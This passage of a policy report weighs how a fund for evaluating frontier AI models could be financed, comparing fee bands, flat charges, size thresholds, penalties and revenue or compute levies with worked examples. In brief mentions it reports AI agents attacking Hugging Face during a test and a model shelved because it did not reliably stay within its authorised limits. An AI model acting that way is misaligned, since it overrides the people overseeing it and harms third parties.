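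- an evaluator working for the fund starts to test the version;
- anyone outside the developer's group, other than an evaluator, starts to use it;
- the developer's own staff or AI agents start to use it for work other than testing it.

A change in deployment that doesn't alter the model's parameters, such as adding a new tool, would also count as a version if it met the bill's test.

Most versions should cost little or nothing. The table below gives one version of the workload bands that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

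| Band (illustration) | What falls into it | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Free | A repair that only tightens safeguards; the first retest of a version after a repair | $0 |
| Minor | Further training with little change in scores on the fund's standard tests; most new features | $250,000 |
| Major | A new base model; a large rise in scores; the removal of an important safeguard; the release of parameters | $2 million |

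Releasing the parameters is in the top band because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards, so evaluators have to test the model without those safeguards.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the fund choose the fee band before the work starts and that evaluators bid for each job with a plan and a price. The fund could then compare those prices with the band's fee and correct the fee the next year.

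### Merged models and renamed updates

A developer could avoid some of the fees by putting several models into one release. Suppose it launches a small, a medium and a large model on the same day under one name. It would pay $2 million if the fund charged for the launch and $6 million if the fund charged for each set of parameters. The higher amount is probably too much, because evaluators can reuse tests across a family of models. A reasonable rule is to charge the full fee for the most capable model and a minor fee for each of the others, or $2.5 million in all. A smaller model would move up a band if the standard tests showed that it was better at something dangerous.

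The FDA has to draw a similar line between new applications and supplements, which are changes to old ones. It publishes guidance on the distinction specifically so that it can assess fees accurately. Since supplements became free, companies have had more reason to file a change as a supplement rather than a new application.

A developer could also present a new model as an update, or split one large improvement into ten updates, each too small to count as major. The fund can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a major evaluation, not with the version before it. If a ten-point gain on a test triggered a major evaluation and each update added two points, the fifth update would trigger one. The tests would have to be short and automatic because they would run on every version, and the fund should keep some of the questions secret so that developers can't train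 on them.

### Previews and internal use

Developers often give a model to selected customers before its general release. Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. This exception makes sense for real testers, but a developer could describe hundreds of paying companies as testers for months. A fee rule could end the exception when the developer charges for access, when more than a set number of organisations have it, or after 60 days. The bill also lets a developer delay publishing its report on a confidential deployment if it sends the report to the government, and the fund would need a copy too.

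Internal use is a much larger gap. A drug maker earns nothing from an unapproved drug, but a developer can immediately use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments. If the fee depended on release, the developer could do this for as long as it liked without paying, even though unreleased models get the least outside scrutiny.

Under the FRONTIER bill, six-monthly assessments of the largest developers would cover their internal use of models, and large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. The fund could use these summaries to find models whose developers should have paid a fee. It would still depend on developers to report the models, and a false report is hard to detect when a model is used only inside the company.

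Even a charge on internal use would not have paid for the inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test, so they fell outside the third trigger on the list above. Such incidents are a reason to keep a yearly charge as well, since the reserve has to exist before they happen.

### A model tested and never released

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. If an evaluation fund had carried out a major evaluation of the model, it would have spent about $2 million and received nothing from a fee due on release.

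The lost $2 million matters less than the conflict of interest. A fund that gets income only when models go on sale benefits financially from each release, even though its job may be to report that a model is dangerous. The FDA partly avoids this conflict by charging companies when they apply. Its yearly fees apply only to approved drugs, but its revenue target doesn't rise with each approval, so another approved drug mainly lowers the fee for the others.

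An evaluation fund should therefore charge when testing starts and keep the money if the developer withholds the model. The developer would owe the same $2 million if it released the model, so the fee doesn't punish it for being careful or give it a reason to prefer either choice.

### Does the fee penalise frequent small releases?

A flat fee for each release would encourage developers to release less often. Suppose developer S releases an improved model every month and developer T makes the same improvements in two large releases a year. At $2 million per release, S would pay $24 million a year and T would pay $4 million. S would have a strong reason to save up its changes, which could make each evaluation harder, since testers would have more new behaviour to examine at once.

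With bands, S would pay $3 million for twelve minor evaluations, which is less than T pays for the same total improvement. The rule on cumulative change would correct that. If two of the twelve updates became major under that rule, S would pay $4 million for those and $2.5 million for the other ten, or $6.5 million in all. The extra $2.5 million pays for ten evaluations that T didn't need.

That difference would hardly influence a developer with billions in revenue, but it would be 5% of sales for a developer with revenue of $50 million. The fund could copy the FDA's limit and charge for no more than five minor evaluations per model family each year, which would cut S's bill to $5.25 million. Other payers would cover the remaining $1.25 million.

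Delay is likely to matter more than the fee. If S had to wait a week for each minor evaluation, it would spend twelve weeks of the year waiting. The fund could let developers release minor updates while evaluators are still testing them, and require a wait only for major ones. Some minor updates would turn out to be dangerous after release, so developers should have to keep the previous version ready and switch back to it if asked.

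### Billing by the hour

The fund could avoid arguments over bands by charging for the time each evaluation takes, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for much of its licensing work. At the invented rate of $10,000 a week used earlier, an evaluator costs $250 an hour. The 70 weeks of specialists' time in a major evaluation would come to 2,800 hours, or $700,000. The developer would pay separately for tokens and human trials.

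Hourly billing handles uncertain workloads well. If a new model needed twice as many hours as expected, the fund would recover the cost at once, without waiting to correct a fee band. A developer that delayed testing would also pay for the delay. If five testers spent two weeks waiting for access, the bill would rise by $100,000.

It would still leave the fund short of money in quiet years. To recover $60 million of fixed costs through the 75,200 hours in the illustrative budget, the fund would have to add about $800 to the hourly rate. If the number of major evaluations then halved, it would lose 28,000 hours of work and more than $22 million toward its fixed costs.

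Hourly billing also creates awkward incentives. An evaluator that finds a serious problem usually needs more time to investigate it, so it would earn more for finding failures, which Kalkar and colleagues want to rule out. The developer would have a reason to press for a short investigation. An evaluator could also work slowly to bill more hours, and the developer would find this hard to prove.

Hourly rates make more sense for work that a developer could have avoided causing, such as waiting for late access or repeating tests because the developer supplied the wrong version. The fund could cap these charges in advance and charge the band price for the rest of the evaluation. Reviews that a regulator orders after an incident could work the same way. Kalkar and colleagues cite Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require an independent "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's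 expense. Either the authority or the firm may appoint that reviewer, but under an AI levy the fund should make the appointment.

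## Decide who is liable: flat charges and size thresholds

Whatever its base, a levy needs a rule for who owes it, and the examples so far have assumed five payers. The rule matters most for a flat charge, which takes the same sum from every developer above a size threshold. The fund only needs to know which companies are above the threshold, and it can calculate its income from their number. But a company just above the threshold owes as much as the largest one, so it has a strong incentive to get back under.

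### The thresholds in law and in proposals

New York's charge and the registration fee in the federal FRONTIER bill apply only to "large" developers. California and Illinois use nearly the same size test as New York to decide who has extra safety duties. Anthropic (2026), which would itself have to pay, proposed a different test in June.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of the company | Period | Affiliates |
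|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year | Counted |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year | Counted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year | Counted |
| FRONTIER bill, large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Total for the previous 36 months | Counted |
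| FRONTIER bill, very large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Total for the previous 36 months | Counted |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | One year | Not mentioned |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three state definitions materially identical. A developer that knows whether it is covered in one state therefore knows whether it is covered in the others, provided it has some activity there. But California has no equivalent of New York's registration requirement and charge, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency is responsible for the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts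 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal figures may change. The FRONTIER bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would leave stricter state laws in place, but the new text had not appeared a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Under that revision, a developer could owe New York's charge and the federal fee in the same year.

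The compute test excludes most companies today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those are roughly right, whether a company pays will soon depend mostly on its size.

The tests pick out quite different companies, as three invented ones illustrate.

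| Illustration | New York | FRONTIER bill, lower tier | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Liable |
| A retailer with revenue of $200 billion that spends $400 million a year on AI, earns $100 million from it and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Liable | Liable | Exempt |
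| A laboratory with AI revenue of $2 billion whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Liable |

The start-up escapes the FRONTIER bill because the bill covers only developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Anthropic covers developers that meet either test, which would include a company like Safe Superintelligence once its research spending passed $1 billion a year. Anthropic also counts AI revenue instead of total revenue, which exempts the retailer but brings back the problem of attributing revenue within a group.

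Two other bills use different criteria. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. A company with two systems earning $300 million each would presumably be exempt. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That definition fits the danger better than a FLOP count, but a fund that used it would have to test a model to determine whether its developer owed the levy.

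### Why a flat charge makes a notch

If five developers share the illustrative $120 million budget equally, each owes $24 million. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $60 billion, and 4.8% for one that has just passed $500 million. A company with revenue of $499 million owes nothing, but would owe $24 million if its revenue rose by $2 million.

A threshold of this kind, where the whole charge falls due at once, is called a notch, and it creates a range of revenue in which a company would be better off smaller. If a developer keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $120 million of extra sales to earn back the $24 million. At any revenue between $500 million and $620 million, it would have more money left if it had stopped at $500 million.

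The same charge would be far too high for the FRONTIER bill's lower tier. A developer can fall into that tier with revenue of $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year, which is less than the charge. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the period, so it may well have investors who could pay. But at that level of spending, the charge would still take about 7% of its AI budget.

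A small flat charge does little harm. New York's administration bill of $10.4 million, divided equally among four developers, is $2.6 million each, or about 0.5% of revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold. Splitting some costs equally is also defensible, because the fund has to keep a file on every developer, however much it sells. A flat charge becomes a problem when it has to fund a whole evaluation budget.

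### How economists measure bunching

Companies that deliberately stay below a notch create a bump in the size distribution just under it. To measure the bump, a researcher sorts companies into narrow size bands, counts the companies in each, and fits a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold. This curve estimates what the distribution would look like without the threshold, and the researcher compares it with the actual counts near the threshold.

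Suppose the curve predicts 20 companies in every band near a threshold, but the last band below it contains 45 and the first three bands above it contain 8, 12 and 15. That is 25 more companies than predicted below the threshold and 25 fewer above it. Dividing 25 by the predicted 20 gives 1.25, so it is as if every company in the first one and a quarter bands above the threshold had moved below it. The method depends on the curve being right, and it can't by itself show whether a company sold less or only reported less.

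### What the studies found

In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied Pakistan's income tax, which applied a higher rate to a person's entire income once it crossed a bracket line. These jumps in tax, called notches, meant that some people could take home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below the lines. But in the ranges where earning less would have raised take-home pay, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of self-employed people did not respond. Many presumably didn't know about the notch or couldn't adjust their income. A developer with a finance department would know about a notch and could adjust to it, so it would probably behave like the most responsive of the self-employed.

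In France, many labour rules begin when a company reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) used data from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer French firms with 50 employees than with 49. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. A $24 million charge at $500 million of revenue is 4.8% of all sales, so companies would have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold than the French firms had.

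Their estimate of the wider damage is much less certain. It is 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall, as they assume for France, and 0.7% if wages adjust freely. Some of the drop at 50 employees may also be false reporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022), Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared companies' declared headcounts with social security records and found a much smaller drop in the records. Like the Danish audits, this is a reason to use figures that a third party has checked.

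The British value added tax has a notch too. A business must register and charge the tax once its sales over 12 months pass a threshold, now £90,000. Li Liu, Benjamin Lockwood and colleagues (2021) found bunching below the threshold in records from 2004 to 2014, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. Yet almost half of the companies below it had registered voluntarily, mostly those that sold to other businesses or bought a lot of supplies, because registered companies can reclaim the tax on their purchases. In *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, Liu, Lockwood and Eddy Tam found that sales growth slowed by about one percentage point as companies came near the threshold. Growth in their costs slowed as well, which suggests that the companies were holding back and not just hiding sales.

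Financial regulation offers the closest match in company size. American listed companies face extra disclosure and governance rules once the value of their publicly traded shares passes certain thresholds, such as $75 million. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found companies bunching below several of these thresholds and estimated the cost that would explain it. For the median company, the rules together cost about 4% of its market value. A similar study of banks, *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023), found that the regulatory costs implied by bunching were substantial but well below what the banks reported. Developers will make similar claims to legislators about the cost of a levy.

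### Splitting one company into several

A company can get under a size threshold without losing sales by splitting into smaller companies. *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds* (Kazuki Onji, 2009) examines Japan's value added tax, which began in 1989. Companies with sales of up to 500 million yen could use a simplified method that assumed a fixed level of purchases and often reduced their tax. A business with sales of 1.8 billion yen could qualify by splitting into four companies with sales of 450 million yen each.

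Onji compared company sizes before and after the tax began and found that they clustered just below the 500 million yen limit afterwards. He attributes this to larger businesses incorporating their parts separately. The clustering fits that explanation well, though some companies may have held back sales, as British ones did. Splitting is the greater danger for an AI levy, because a developer can do it with paperwork. One with $1.2 billion in revenue could form three companies with $400 million each and owe nothing, unless the law combines their revenue.

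### Applying the evidence to ten payers

All of these studies rely on hundreds or thousands of companies near a threshold. A levy on frontier developers might have ten payers, with perhaps one or two near $500 million in any year. That is too few companies to fit a smooth curve. If a developer reported revenue of $490 million, the fund could not tell statistically whether the company was avoiding the levy or just growing, and would have to look at its contracts.

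Developers also grow much faster than French factories or British shops. A laboratory whose revenue triples every year would go from $500 million to $620 million in under two and a half months, so turning away customers to postpone a $24 million charge would be foolish. Real bunching on revenue is therefore likely to be rare among fast-growing laboratories and more plausible for a company whose AI sales have levelled off.

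Bunching on compute is different because a developer decides the size of a training run in advance. Suppose a company with revenue of $600 million plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. If it stopped just short of 10^26, it would avoid the $24 million charge and save about $10 million in computing, at the prices used earlier, and the model would hardly be worse.

The studies can't measure how one payer's choice affects the others. Under a value added tax, one business that stays small makes no difference to the rest, but under a cost-recovery levy with ten payers, each exit raises the bill for those who remain and may push out the next company. Suppose ten developers are above a revenue threshold of $500 million and owe $12 million each. Seven are very large, and the other three have revenues of $520 million, $550 million and $570 million. At a profit of 20 cents per extra dollar of revenue, $12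 million is worth avoiding up to a revenue of $560 million, so the two smallest cut back to stay below the threshold. The remaining eight then owe $15 million each, which is worth avoiding up to $575 million, so the third cuts back as well. The remaining seven owe $17.1 million each, an increase of 43%.

The example assumes that companies can trim their sales exactly and care about nothing else. Real developers would adjust more slowly, and their investors would dislike the cut in sales. But a flat charge in a small market would still clearly push developers towards trimming sales. Evidence from larger markets supports the claim that companies respond to notches, but it gives no usable estimate of how many developers would.

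### Charging the excess or phasing the charge in

The simplest defence is to charge only for revenue above the threshold. The next table shows this for five invented developers with combined revenue of about $100.5 billion, using a rate of 0.122% on the excess. The middle column instead shows a flat charge that phases in, from nothing at $500 million of revenue to the full amount at $1.5 billion.

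| Revenue (illustration) | Flat charge | Flat charge, phased in | Charge on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $501 million | $24 million | $34,000 | $1,200 |
| $1 billion | $24 million | $17.1 million | $0.6 million |
| $9 billion | $24 million | $34.3 million | $10.4 million |
| $30 billion | $24 million | $34.3 million | $36.1 million |
| $60 billion | $24 million | $34.3 million | $72.9 million |

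Phasing in the charge removes the cliff, but each extra dollar of sales between $500 million and $1.5 billion still adds 3.4 cents to the levy, and the $1 billion developer still owes 1.7% of its revenue. A narrow range would be much worse. If the original $24 million charge were phased in between $500 million and $600 million, each extra dollar would add 24 cents, and a developer with a profit of 20 cents on the dollar would again lose money by growing. At that profit, the range has to be more than $120 million wide for growth to be profitable.

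Charging only the excess leaves the smallest payer with a bill of $1,200 and almost no reason to stay under the threshold. It also reduces the reward for splitting a company. Each new company gets another $500 million allowance, which saves about $612,000 a year at a rate of 0.122%. Avoiding the flat charge saves $24 million, about 40 times as much. Legal fees and disruption would use up much of the smaller saving.

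The drawback is that the levy is no longer flat, so the fund has to measure each developer's revenue accurately, not just check whether it exceeds the threshold. The largest developer also pays 61% of the budget, which gives it a strong interest in how the levy's terms are defined.

### Counting several years

A test based on one calendar year gives companies a reason to move sales across the year's end. A developer expecting $510 million in revenue could delay $15 million of invoices from December to January and finish the year at $495 million. The FRONTIER bill makes this harder by adding up revenue over the previous 36 months and repeating the test on the first day of every month. Moving a sale by a few weeks then changes the total only if it moves the sale into or out of the 36-month period.

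Averaging revenue over a long window delays coverage of fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue is $100 million, then $300 million, then $900 million, its three-year average is $433 million. A $500 million threshold on the average would exempt it, while New York's test would cover it. The bill avoids this problem by setting its lower revenue threshold very low. A levy could instead cover a developer if either its latest year or its three-year average is above the threshold, which would also keep a company from dropping out after a single bad year.

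### Adding up the group

An affiliate rule adds together the figures of all companies under common control, which defeats the kind of splitting that Onji described. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a better template than the federal bill because it covers control exercised "directly or indirectly" and avoids the federal bill's apparent gap for a parent that owns its subsidiary outright. Its definition of a person also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover two independent companies that each train half of a model.

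Neither text defines control. Suppose a group with revenue of $200 billion sets up a training company, keeps 45% of it and sells the rest to friendly investors. The new company licenses its model back to the group for $400 million a year. If the group owned 55%, its revenue would count and the training company would be liable. At 45%, the training company may be a developer with revenue of $400 million, which is below New York's threshold, and the group has arguably not trained a model.

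New York requires a private developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. For a listed company, the figure is 50%. But only large developers file these statements, so the company in the example wouldn't file one, and the office wouldn't see the ownership that might make it count as large. A levy law should require ownership details from every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

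It could then treat a 25% stake as control, the figure used earlier for cloud providers. It could also count a company as part of another's group for the levy if it gets most of its revenue, funding or computing from that other company. This would include some genuine start-ups whose main investor is a cloud company. That is tolerable if group membership decides only who owes a small charge on the excess, but it would be too harsh if it also exposed the investor to criminal liability or an operating ban.

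A group could also move each year's training into a new company, which would have no revenue from the previous calendar year. The affiliate rule deals with this while the group controls the new company, but not if the group sells it to the managers or a partner. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, emergency orders against a dangerous model bind a developer's "successors and assigns" as well as its affiliates, but the size tests don't mention successors or assigns. A levy law should include them in its size tests, so that whoever takes over the model or the staff also takes on the revenue history.

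Contract training is partly covered already. Both New York and the federal bill define a developer as one that has trained a model or "initiated the training", so the contractor counts, and the customer that ordered the model probably does too. If each has revenue of $450 million, neither is large under New York's test, but the federal bill would count either one as large if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous 36 months. If both are large, the fund might bill both for the same model, depending on the levy's base. The cleanest rule would make the company that controls the finished model's parameters liable and require the contractor to report every training run above the compute threshold. The contractor would owe the levy if its customer didn't pay.

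Each of these rules adds a definition that lawyers can dispute. This is another reason to prefer a charge on the excess, because a dispute over $612,000 is less likely to reach court than one over $24 million.

### Penalties for not paying

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day applies to missing or false filings (National Law Review, 2026). For an unpaid assessment, the office can instead demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The act uses the term "civil penalty" for the daily sum but not for this second amount. If the clause doubles the bill, it is a serious penalty. But a developer could argue that it only lets the office collect the original debt, in which case paying late would cost almost nothing. The office should settle the point by rule before the first bills go out.

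A developer that never files would owe $365,000 a year in daily penalties, compared with an assessment of $2.6 million in the equal-shares example. It therefore gains by not filing unless the office finds it and adds the unpaid assessment.

The FRONTIER bill charges $10,000 for each day that a fee is late, which would be heavy for a registration fee but light for an evaluation levy. On a $24 million levy, a year's delay would cost $3.65 million, and the penalties would take more than six years to equal the levy. A company that could earn or save 8% a year on its cash would gain $1.92 million by paying a year late, so it would still lose by waiting. At that rate, the gain would equal the penalty for a levy of about $46 million. The $72.9 million payer in the last table would gain about $5.8 million by paying a year late, well above the penalty.

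The bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking the section that contains the fee. A court would probably apply the more specific $10,000 penalty, but the text doesn't rule out the larger one. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but it has no levy to enforce.

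The main deterrent in both New York and the federal bill is the ban on operating a frontier model while the charge is unpaid, which applies statewide under the first and nationwide under the second. A laboratory with revenue of $20 billion earns about $55 million a day. If 5% of that came from New York, a ban there would cost it $2.7 million a day, and after nine days its losses would exceed a $24 million levy.

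Officials may hesitate to use so large a threat, because hospitals and banks that had built a model into their systems would lose it along with the developer, over a debt that might be in dispute. A levy law should put smaller steps first. It could charge interest above the market rate from the first day, plus 2% of the unpaid amount each month. On $24 million paid six months late, with interest at 8% a year, that comes to about $3.8 million. Unlike a fixed daily sum, the charge rises with the size of the debt. After 90 days, the developer could lose the right to release new models, and only later the right to run existing ones.

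A developer that disputes its bill should have to pay first and get a refund with interest if it wins. Otherwise the fund would have to cover the unpaid amount from its reserve, and with ten payers a single dispute could delay more than half of a year's income. The developer's corporate group should also be jointly liable for the debt, because a training company whose only assets are rented chips has little to lose from a fine.

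## Compare the bases and combine them in one schedule

Every base has its own weakness, and the easiest way to compare them is to raise the same $120 million from the same companies using each one. The five developers below are invented and are not companies A to E from earlier illustrations. A and D sell only models. B and C are large groups with other businesses, and C gives its models away, so its attributed revenue comes from using them inside its other products. E distils its models from stronger ones.

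| Illustration | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10^26 FLOP) | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Compute spending | $40 billion | $60 billion | $48 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $160 billion |
| Attributed revenue | $60 billion | $30 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $96 billion |
| Major releases | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Dividing $120 million by each total gives the rate, and multiplying the rate by a developer's own figure gives its bill.

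| Base (bills in $ million) | Rate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $4 million per 10^26 FLOP | 32 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 4 |
| Compute spending | 0.075% | 30 | 45 | 36 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Revenue | 0.125% | 75 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Release fee | $6 million each | 36 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Flat charge | $24 million each | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

C owes $2.5 million if the levy is based on revenue and $36 million if it is based on compute spending, because it spends heavily on models that bring in little money. E owes $1.5 million based on compute spending and $24 million based on releases, because distillation lets it release many models cheaply. B's bill varies least because B is large on every measure. A and B would pay least under a flat charge, C and D under a revenue levy, and E under a compute spending levy, so a legislature that consults the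 industry should expect each company to recommend the basis under which it pays least.

At the budgeted $2 million for each major evaluation, evaluating the models of developers A, B, C, D and E would cost $12 million, $10 million, $6 million, $4 million and $8 million respectively. Under a revenue levy, C, D and E would each pay less than their evaluations cost. E would also pay less than its evaluations cost under both compute bases. A fund could still cover its costs because A and B would make up the difference, but they would then be paying for tests of their competitors' models.

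### How one developer's choice changes the others' bills

Under cost recovery the budget is fixed, so the other developers pay whatever one developer saves. The next table shows how three decisions change each developer's bill, with each decision applied to the base where it matters most.

| Decision (changes in $ million) | Base | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E splits into two exempt companies | Flat charge | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 | −24 |
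| C begins to charge for its models | Revenue | −15 | −7.5 | +23.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| A merges three releases into one | Release fee | −9.3 | +3.3 | +2 | +1.3 | +2.7 |

The first row assumes that the law exempts developers that used less than 10^26 FLOP in the year, and that each half of E used 0.5 × 10^26. The exemption makes splitting profitable. Without it, the two halves would owe $20 million each, and E would lose $16 million by splitting. Under a revenue levy, the same split would shift only $3.75 million to other developers, and A would pay about $2.4 million of that. An affiliate rule would stop E from gaining by splitting on any base, as long as the two halves stayed under common control.

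In the second row, C's attributed revenue rises from $2 billion to $26 billion. A's bill falls by a fifth, even though no developer is avoiding the levy and the evaluators have the same work to do. If C went back to giving its models away, A's bill would rise again. Under a revenue levy, each developer's bill therefore depends partly on how its competitors choose to make money.

In the third row, A launches three models on one day, which cuts its releases from six to four. The fund still has to test the same models, so the fee per release rises from $6 million to about $6.7 million. A saves $9.3 million, and E, which releases often and earns little, pays more than a quarter of that.

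### Scoring the five bases

The ratings below apply the four tests from the US Government Accountability Office's guide. They are judgements, and adding them up would wrongly treat the four tests as equally important.

| Base | Revenue adequacy | Equity | Efficiency | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Compute spending | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
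| Revenue | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Release fee | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Flat charge | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |

In theory, all five bases raise the full budget, so the ratings for revenue adequacy reflect how easily the money could fall short. Training runs are large and irregular, and developers decide how many releases to make. Revenue is steadier, but A accounts for 62.5% of it. If A left and the budget stayed the same, the other four would each pay about 2.7 times as much. With compute spending as the base, B pays the most, and if it left, the others would each pay 1.6 times as much.

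None of the bases rates above "fair" on equity. Revenue and spending reflect each developer's ability to pay, while release fees reflect the work each developer causes, and no single measure can account for both. The flat charge accounts for neither, and would take 2.4% of D's revenue and 0.04% of A's.

The release fee is inefficient mainly because it is high. At $6 million, it is three times the cost of an evaluation, so a developer gains a lot by merging or postponing releases. Levies on revenue and spending do better because rates of around 0.1% are too low to change many decisions. The flat charge rates poorly because the amount owed jumps at its threshold.

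Compute spending gets a poor rating for administration mainly because American cloud providers don't yet have to identify the developers that would owe the levy. Revenue gets only a fair rating because B and C would have to attribute part of their revenue. If a law required cloud providers to identify these developers, the choice between compute spending and revenue would be close.

### A two-part schedule

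The fund can combine a release fee with a levy on revenue, using each to cover the costs it suits. Each developer pays $2 million per major release, the cost of evaluating it, so the 20 releases bring in $40 million. The remaining $80 million covers permanent staff, minor evaluations and the reserve, and the five developers share it in proportion to revenue. The rate is $80 million ÷ $96 billion, or about 0.083%.

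| Illustration ($ million) | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release fees | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Share by revenue | 50 | 25 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 80 |
| **Bill** | **62** | **35** | **7.7** | **4.8** | **10.5** | **120** |

Under the two-part schedule, every developer pays at least the cost of its own major evaluations. If A cancels two releases, its bill and the fund's spending both fall by $4 million, and nobody else's bill changes. With release fees alone, the same cancellations would cut the fund's income by $12 million and its spending by $4 million. If all five developers doubled their releases, the two-part schedule would automatically raise the extra $40 million needed, while a levy on revenue alone would leave a gap four times the reserve.

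A developer also saves less by merging releases. If A merged its three models and paid one fee, it would avoid $4 million in fees, but the shared part would rise by $4 million, and A pays 62.5% of that part. Its net saving would be $1.5 million instead of $9.3 million.

If the shared part of the levy covers minor evaluations, developers pay nothing extra to have a repair checked. A major evaluation then costs a developer $2 million more than a minor one, up from $1.75 million under the earlier bands.

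Kalkar and colleagues also want a sliding scale based on company size alongside their workload bands. They propose that an independent body approve a separate scope and budget for extra assessments, such as a second opinion on disputed findings. The reserve could pay for that work without changing either part of the schedule.

### How Australia's prudential regulator combines two levies

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds that hold about A$10.1 trillion, and levies on those institutions pay for nearly all of its work. The method in APRA's *Cost recovery implementation statement 2026* (2026) starts from a budget, which requires A$253.3 million from industry for the year to June 2027.

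APRA's staff record how they spend their time. On a four-year average, they spend 56% of it supervising particular institutions and 44% on work for the whole system, such as writing standards. APRA divides the cost of supervision among industries according to staff time and collects it through a "restricted" levy, which is a percentage of each institution's assets with a minimum and a maximum. It collects the cost of system-wide work through an "unrestricted" levy, which is a percentage of assets with no minimum or maximum. The table gives the resulting bills for banks.

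| Bank's assets | Restricted levy | Unrestricted levy | Total | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$50 million | A$22,500 | A$400 | A$22,900 | 0.046% |
| A$5 billion | A$101,800 | A$37,400 | A$139,200 | 0.0028% |
| A$100 billion | A$2,035,700 | A$747,900 | A$2,783,600 | 0.0028% |
| A$800 billion | A$8,500,000 | A$5,983,000 | A$14,483,000 | 0.0018% |

The restricted levy has a minimum and a maximum because it covers the work of supervision. Even a tiny bank takes some staff time, and supervising one bank eight times as large as another doesn't take eight times as much. At the 2026–27 rates, the minimum applies to banks with assets below about A$1.1 billion and the maximum to those above about A$418 billion. The unrestricted levy has no limits because it reflects the damage that an institution's failure could do, which keeps growing with its size.

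APRA also checks the limits against its time records. The records showed that the minimums were too low, and the minimum for banks has risen from A$490 in 2014–15 to A$22,500.

A third group of charges covers work that a particular company requests. A new bank pays A$110,000 for its licence application. Banks that want to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need also pay for APRA to assess and monitor those models. For 2025–26, this charge was A$716,000 for each of the four largest banks and A$76,000 for Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, which was still seeking approval.

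The AI schedule would also separate the cost of work for one company from the cost of work for everyone. APRA uses a company's assets to approximate the cost of work for that company, and its maximum levy corrects for overestimates at the largest companies. An evaluation fund can count evaluations directly, so its release fee needs no such correction. But the fund should keep time records, as APRA does, because they are the best evidence of whether a major evaluation costs $2 million.

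### Minimum charges, caps and a second base

The two-part schedule still charges C only $7.7 million and collects more than half the budget from A. The next table shows three possible adjustments that would change this, each applied separately.

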